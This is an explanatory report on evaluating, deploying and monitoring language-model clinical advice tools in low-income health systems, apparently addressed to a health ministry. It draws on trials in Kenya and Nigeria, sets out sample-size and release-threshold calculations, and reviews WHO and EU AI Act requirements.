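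The summary also describes the tool as safe. Reviewers judged that it caused none of the serious events, and 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the group without it. These numbers are reassuring but too small to exclude a rare harm. The interval for the odds ratio between the groups runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of a serious event to almost a doubling.

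The researchers had planned for a much bigger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The earlier Penda study suggests a more realistic estimate. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall by about 13%, from 20 to 17.5 per 1,000 patients. That reduction is well within the trial's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

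Detecting such a difference takes an enormous trial. The usual formula is

patients per group ≈ 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The 1.5, which the Penda researchers also assumed, is included because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With failure rates of 2.0% and 1.75%, and a tenth of patients lost to follow-up, the trial would need roughly 150,000 patients.

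### Better notes, similar treatment

The trial repeated the earlier finding that the tool improves records. Physicians rated a sample of 2,000 visits, and the odds that clinicians had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, and specific treatments hardly changed. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. The tool also made no clear difference to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which was more than the model cost to run.

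A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4%. This time the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial better reflects ordinary use but perhaps shows less about what the tool could achieve with coaching.

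The trial may have underestimated any benefit from the tool. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool had begun to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and some of them may have been in the trial's group without the tool. Penda also had regular audits and feedback, so its care was probably already better than average.

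### Two care plans for each patient in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found a way to learn more from far fewer patients. They worked in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers, who have three years of training and often run rural clinics.

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
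2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.
5. The physician compared both versions of the health worker's plan, in random order and without being told which one the model had influenced.

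Each patient has a plan from before the advice and one from after it, so differences between patients cancel out, as in a matched language test. No patient was treated based on the model's advice, so the design is also safer than an ordinary trial, but it can't measure patients' recovery.

The health workers liked the advice. They changed prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and said that the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had examined the patients saw almost no improvement:

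| Who judged the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −1 point (−4 to +2) |
| The same physicians, selected patients | 59 | 93% | −4 points (−13 to +6) |
| Academic physicians reading the notes, same selected patients | 59 | 63% | −16 points (−24 to −7) |

An evaluator who asked only the academic physicians would have judged the model a clear success. But the contrast is less certain than it looks, because the two intervals for the 59 patients overlap and the patients were not typical. The researchers had picked cases with very harmful original plans or large changes in the physician's rating. The strongest evidence is the first row, which makes a large improvement across all patients unlikely.

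Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often recommended that health workers act on it, even though its instructions listed this as a low priority. The academic physicians valued that advice more than the physicians on site did. The academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risk, or the physicians on site may have known that a patient who had come about a painful leg was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets.

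The laboratory tests provide an objective check on the advice. After receiving it, health workers ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests, which was mostly sensible because the study took place in the dry season and few patients had malaria. One of the cancelled tests would have been positive. The model's advice in that case was to confirm a positive result before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The advice also led to 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and each set of extra tests found only one additional case.

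The physicians were not a perfect standard either. Of 49 patients whose results indicated anaemia, they had ordered a test for only 4, the same number as the health workers had before receiving the advice. A suggestion was therefore not always wrong just because the physician would have rejected it.

### Which explanation fits

These studies suggest several reasons why a model that beats doctors on written cases may do little for patients.

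Members of the public often left out important symptoms in the Bean trial, but missing information seems to explain only a small part of the problem in Kano. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and asking the model to comment again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but its suggestions about drugs barely changed. The test may not capture the full effect of missing information, because the physicians' notes may have left things out too.

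Health workers' choices about which advice to follow matter more in some clinics than in others. In Kano, the model made almost four suggestions per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so they chose only slightly better than chance. Persuading them to follow more advice would have led them to adopt many poor suggestions along with the good ones. At Penda, the panel approved of 92% of the red alerts it reviewed, so encouraging clinicians to act on them looks more promising.

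That difference may be smaller than it seems. Penda's panel used written records to judge the AI's advice, while the Kano study compared AI advice with the decisions of someone who had examined the patient. A physician who had examined Penda's patients might have rated the alerts lower.

The low failure rate is probably the most important explanation for the trial's result on its main outcome. Clinicians made treatment errors in about half of the visits in the earlier Penda study, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors evidently caused no harm detectable within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial co-author Alastair Denniston similarly says that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without much treatment. Rare outcomes can't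 explain the results in Kano, where physicians found errors in nearly two thirds of the original plans and the advice removed hardly any of those errors.

Newer models might do better. Penda used GPT-4o instead of a reasoning model, partly because a slower model would have given its advice too late in the visit. Studies of a model often appear long after better models have replaced it. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian evaluation of ChatGPT-3.5, was published as late as November 2026. A stronger model would probably have made fewer poor suggestions in Kano. If the panel's ratings are right, it would have less room to improve on Penda's red alerts, because clinicians were already ignoring much of the good advice.

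Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot for moving patients from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with a community. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record real consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda. The recordings would include the details that written questions leave out.

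### Measuring outcomes in the ministry's own clinics

The ministry cares most about how a nurse decides whether to send a child to a hospital half a day away, when a mistake could be fatal. The Penda trial doesn't cover that decision. It excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, and it took place in urban clinics that had electronic records and an internet connection reliable enough to use GPT-4o.

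The ministry could begin with the Kano design, since it can't run a trial with 150,000 patients. A nurse would see each of a few hundred sick children and write one plan before consulting the model and another afterward. A physician would then see and treat the child. This would show whether the model's advice improves referral decisions before any child's treatment depends on it. The physicians should decide what to do before seeing the nurse's plans, and the ministry should follow up with the children to check whether the physicians were right.

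If the advice helps, a randomised trial could concentrate on children with danger signs, whose outcomes are worse, so an improvement would be easier to detect. The trial should measure how many of these children die, how many reach hospital in time and how many families make the journey unnecessarily. Randomising whole clinics would stop nurses from sharing the model's advice across groups. Before randomising, the ministry should match the clinics by patient numbers and past referral rates, so that the comparison depends less on statistical adjustment.

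## Deciding on deployment and monitoring the model in use

The ministry's tests will probably give mixed results. A model might write fuller advice than a junior doctor, score a few points lower in the local language and miss a danger sign in one child. The ministry can release the model, hold it back or release it only for some tasks. It should write down its rule for choosing before it sees the results, because people who have worked on a project for a year can usually find a reason to excuse one bad answer.

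### Averages and critical failures

The simplest rule is to release the model if its average score passes a threshold. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a stricter rule for systems that patients talk to. Evaluators first define the intended use, and clinicians decide which mistakes count as critical failures. The system must then pass separate checks, such as whether it recognises danger, can hand the patient over to a person who is realistically available, and gives spoken advice that patients understand well enough to act on. Hussein calls the safety checks non-compensatory gates, meaning a good result elsewhere can't make up for failing one.

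Hussein illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Somali-language service that follows up patients after surgery. One missed warning sign could block its release even if its average performance is good. This might be sensible. In an invented example, the service handles 196 of 200 test calls correctly and tells the other four patients, who have a fever and a red, swollen wound, to rest at home. Its average of 98% looks excellent, but if only ten of the 200 patients had an infected wound, it missed 40% of the infections.

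UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, assessed written cases. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately.

Hussein describes the proposal as an untested concept and sets no universal thresholds. It also leaves a practical problem for anyone who applies it strictly. If a single critical failure blocks release, the result depends heavily on how many tests the evaluator runs. The table gives the chance that a model passes with no failures:

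| True rate of critical failures | 50 tests | 300 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% | 1% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

If a single harmful answer fails a model, a dangerous model has a decent chance of passing a short test, while a much safer one will probably fail a long test. The ministry should therefore fix the length of the test in advance. It could keep the absolute rule for a short list of failures that clinicians have named, such as advising a nurse to send home a child who can't drink, and run each of those cases many times. For other harmful answers, it could set a maximum rate.

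### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the model gives no harmful answers in 300 tests. If its true rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a true rate of about 1% remains plausible. A handy approximation is

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests, if none of them failed

If nurses consult the model 100,000 times a year, a 1% rate of harmful answers means 1,000 a year. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would take 3,000 test questions with no harmful answers. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones nurses ask, so 300 easy questions are weak evidence of how the model handles emergencies.

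One harmful answer in 300 would raise the limit on the overall rate only from 1% to about 1.6%. The ministry may learn more from the content of that answer, especially if it reveals a mistake the model will repeat whenever a similar child comes in.

Measuring harm to patients takes far more data. Suppose treatment currently fails for 2% of patients, and the ministry wants to detect a rise to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs

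7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800 patients

This assumes that patients' results are independent, but patients at the same clinic share nurses and drug shortages. If the ministry randomises whole clinics, it has to multiply the number by

1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. With 200 patients per clinic and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, and each group needs roughly 11,400 patients in 57 clinics. That is more than twice the size of each group in the Penda trial. Most ministries will have to decide before they can rule out a serious increase in harm, then keep counting harms after release.

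### What to compare the model with

A rule that demands no mistakes from a model could keep out a tool that makes care safer. Consider an invented district where 1,000 sick children visit clinics each year and 50 of them need hospital care:

| | Children wrongly kept at the clinic | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 10 | 100 |
| Nurses with the local model | 6 | 150 |
| Nurses with a frontier model, in English | 3 | 120 |

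The local model is far from perfect, and it is worse than the frontier model in English, so families who speak the local language benefit less than they could. These shortcomings justify further work on the model, but they are a poor reason to withhold it from a clinic that can't use the better one. With the local model, four more of these children reach hospital than under current care, and 50 more families make a wasted journey. Current care is the most relevant standard for the release decision, although the ministry still has to judge whether the extra wasted journeys are acceptable.

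The totals can hide new harms. For example, the six children kept at the clinic might include three whom the nurse would have referred if the model's advice hadn't reassured her. The ministry should count those children separately, which it can do if nurses write a plan before they see the advice. A high number would be a reason to change how the model gives advice, perhaps by preventing it from advising against a referral.

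People in places without a clinician can usually still get some care. A mother may ask a drug seller, telephone a relative who is a nurse or set off for the hospital. If the model persuades her to stay at home, she loses that care, and comparing the model with no care at all would leave out this loss. The comparison also needs updating when care improves. Otherwise, the model's past advantage over an empty clinic may be used to justify never hiring staff.

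### Early use or local proof first

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, makes a strong practical case for early use. It runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. In NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), Jacaranda's technology director, Jay Patel, points out that a woman in rural Kenya who starts bleeding at 2 a.m. can't just search the web. Lisa Mushega, a policy expert at a Kenyan health coalition that includes Jacaranda, has met women who used the service to recognise signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. These accounts show that the service can help, but women it failed may be less likely to share their stories.

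Cost also favours early use. Rutunda and colleagues paid Rwandan nurses about $3.80 and general practitioners about $5.43 per written answer, rates they consider probably higher than normal pay. The models' answers cost an average of $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which needs more tokens for the same content. At these prices, a health service could easily afford the model for every community health worker, even if it could never afford to have a doctor on the phone for each of them.

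Some evidence suggests that AI can reach people whom health services often miss. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* describes a multilingual system that phoned patients about bowel cancer screening. Spanish speakers agreed to take a test more often than English speakers (18.2% compared with 7.1%). This is encouraging, but the AI called both groups, so the comparison doesn't show how many would have agreed if a person had called. Offering a screening test is also much less risky than advising on a sick child.

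People who want local proof before deployment worry about mistakes that nobody notices. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher quoted by NPR, asks whether someone would catch the mistake, and how quickly, if a woman described something urgent and the system treated it as routine. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of models for advice after childbirth, calls for prospective clinical validation and tests of the local workflow before such models are used in care.

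The two sides partly agree. Rutunda and colleagues see great promise in their results but still want field studies that measure health outcomes. Smisha Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University, who values PROMPTS because it lets mothers choose the subject, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions. Riskier uses need stronger evidence, so a model could start by answering questions about food in pregnancy after modest local tests. A nurse could check samples of its answers while the ministry gathers local evidence on referral advice.

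### How PROMPTS handles urgent messages

PROMPTS began as an automated reminder service, but mothers started writing back. According to NPR, it now receives 15,000 questions a day from patients of public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties, in English, Swahili and Sheng, a mixture of the two. According to The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, a customised language model called UlizaMama powers the helpdesk.

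The system flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. These bypass the AI and go into a separate queue, where a nurse can see the woman's earlier questions and call her. A team of 18 nurses monitors the service around the clock, answers questions and audits the AI's answers.

If the 7% applies to all 15,000 questions, the nurses receive about 1,050 flagged messages a day. If each nurse works five days a week, about 13 are on duty each day, and each handles about 80 flagged messages. That leaves six minutes per message in an eight-hour shift, before any auditing. A more cautious system that flagged 14% would halve this time, and a woman who was bleeding might wait longer behind others who weren't.

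Sofi's question is about the 13,950 messages a day that the system doesn't flag. If one in 1,000 of them were urgent, the system would miss about 14 women a day. Nurses who checked a random 200 of these messages a day would find an urgent one only about once every five days. They could find more by also searching for words such as "bleeding" in each language, or by asking hospitals whether women who arrived late had texted the service first.

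*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of PROMPTS. The trial tested the whole platform, including its reminders and information messages, so it can't show how much the language model contributes or how often the model misses an emergency. Answering those questions requires continuous monitoring.

### What to log and when to escalate

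Few medical chatbots have had such monitoring. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports that systematic reviews consistently find a lack of assessment after deployment. For its own clinics, the ministry could record:

- the question as the nurse typed or spoke it, and the transcript if there was one
- the exact model version, its instructions and any guideline text it received
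- the answer, and whether the system flagged the case
- how long a flagged case waited for a person
- what the nurse did, and what happened to the patient

Without the transcript, speech errors can look like bad medical advice. *Beyond accuracy* also recommends removing identifying details, limiting access to the records and giving staff a way to report unsafe answers. To learn patients' outcomes, the ministry would need to keep a protected link to their records.

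Escalation rules should cover vague messages as well as obvious emergencies. *Script Gap* (2025), which studied messages about mothers and newborns in India, instructed models to choose emergency when it was unclear whether a message described one or just lacked information. This rule suits a service with a nurse on call, but in a clinic half a day from hospital it could send many families on needless journeys. An unclear case there should first trigger a question or a call to a clinician.

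Giving the model a narrower job can also limit the risk. *MATRI* (2026) describes an Indian maternal health assistant that answers routine questions, recognises symptoms that need care the same day or sooner, and tells users where to get help, but doesn't diagnose. Its developers tested it on 781 real questions, which were often short, incomplete and in mixed languages.

The ministry also needs a rule for switching the model off. It could stop using the model for a task after one confirmed failure from the clinicians' short list, and investigate if the rate of other harmful answers rises above the limit it set before release. Clinics should keep their paper guidelines up to date so that nurses can use them while the model is off.

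### When to retest

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* notes that ChatGPT Health was tested at a single point in time and that updates may change its performance. The ministry should retest after any change to the model, its instructions, its compression, the speech recogniser or the national guidelines. Where the supplier allows it, the ministry should keep the old version running until the new one passes.

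The ministry should test the old and new versions on the same questions, including every case that has caused trouble in the clinics. It shouldn't excuse a new failure on the clinicians' short list, even if the average improves. Simulated users can extend the test at little expense. *SIM-UT* (2026) includes one who writes short, direct messages in mixed Swahili and English, along with a rubric for checking whether advice is practical in Kenya. Since simulated patients tend to be too alike, the ministry should add recent questions from its own logs.

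A fixed test also helps separate a change in the model from a change in the patients. Jacaranda told NPR that it is starting to see more reports of headaches and swelling during extreme heat. These can also be signs of pre-eclampsia, so a heatwave could raise the share of flagged messages even if the model stayed the same. If the flagged share rises but results on the fixed test don't change, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, such as symptoms brought on by heat, than a change in the model.

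### What it costs to check the answers

Having experts check every answer would be safer, but it soon becomes unaffordable. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that reviewing one question per worker every working day would cost over $13 million a year. They assume each review would cost a tenth of the $9.17 they paid their own evaluators, which seems reasonable because those evaluators scored every answer on 11 qualities. At the full fee, the annual cost would exceed $130 million.

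The estimate implies about 14 million questions a year. At the prices in the study, models could answer all of them in Kinyarwanda for about $62,000. Checking the answers would cost roughly 200 times as much, so a ministry that budgets only for the model would leave out most of the cost of running it safely.

Reviewing a random 1% of a year's answers, about 140,000, would cost about $130,000. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, reviewers would see about 14 of the year's 1,400 dangerous answers. This is enough to estimate the rate roughly, but it wouldn't protect patients whose answers weren't reviewed. The ministry should therefore spend part of the budget on immediate review of high-risk cases and part on random checks. Rutunda and colleagues want researchers to develop automated monitoring, but an LLM judge would first need to be checked against local clinicians' judgments in the local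 language.

### What current rules ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multi-modal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'* reports an example from the guidance, in which a model that summarises treatment for a health ministry in a low-income country might describe an approach that only suits a rich one.

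According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for health care, "as resources permit". It also recommends that, after a large-scale release, independent auditors publish results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. The ministry could add language and district. WHO's guidance isn't binding, and a country with few regulators may have nobody to do this work.

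The European Union's AI Act is binding within its scope, and its data rules come close to requiring developers to consider transfer. The current wording of *Article 10* (European Commission) requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Where that purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measures, much as in a BenchmarkCard. But the article doesn't mention language, and good data alone doesn't show that patients benefit.

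These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* places medical devices in the later group. Stand-alone systems already on the market by December 2027 will generally be exempt unless developers substantially modify them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

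The duties for medical devices could also shrink, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit some of them, including those in Article 10, if product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. A ministry outside the EU can't enforce these rules, but it can ask a supplier that sells the same product in Europe for its documentation, which may describe only European patients.

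National regulators can ask for similar information. In its guidelines on medical software, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority asks developers to describe the source and size of their training, validation and test data and to explain why the data is suitable. This would help a reviewer spot test data that includes no local patients. The ministry should ask its own regulator early whether the planned use makes the model a medical device, because this may determine what evidence the supplier has to provide.

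### What developers' own guidance covers

Developers have begun to share advice on testing models in several languages, but it focuses on security. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, addresses the risk that people might use a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attack computer systems. It doesn't cover medical accuracy, so a developer could follow all of it without checking whether a model gives correct drug doses in Hausa.

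Some of the Frontier Model Forum's methods would still work in medicine. The Forum recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and reporting results by language, type of harm and disagreement between raters instead of as one overall score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a product may have extra safety filters that work well only in English.

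According to the brief, no developer can fully test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It suggests thorough coverage for high-priority languages, basic coverage for others, and, for languages with little text, a minimum level of safety plus some targeted research. The ministry's local language would probably fall into the last group, so the ministry shouldn't expect a developer's multilingual testing to replace its own.
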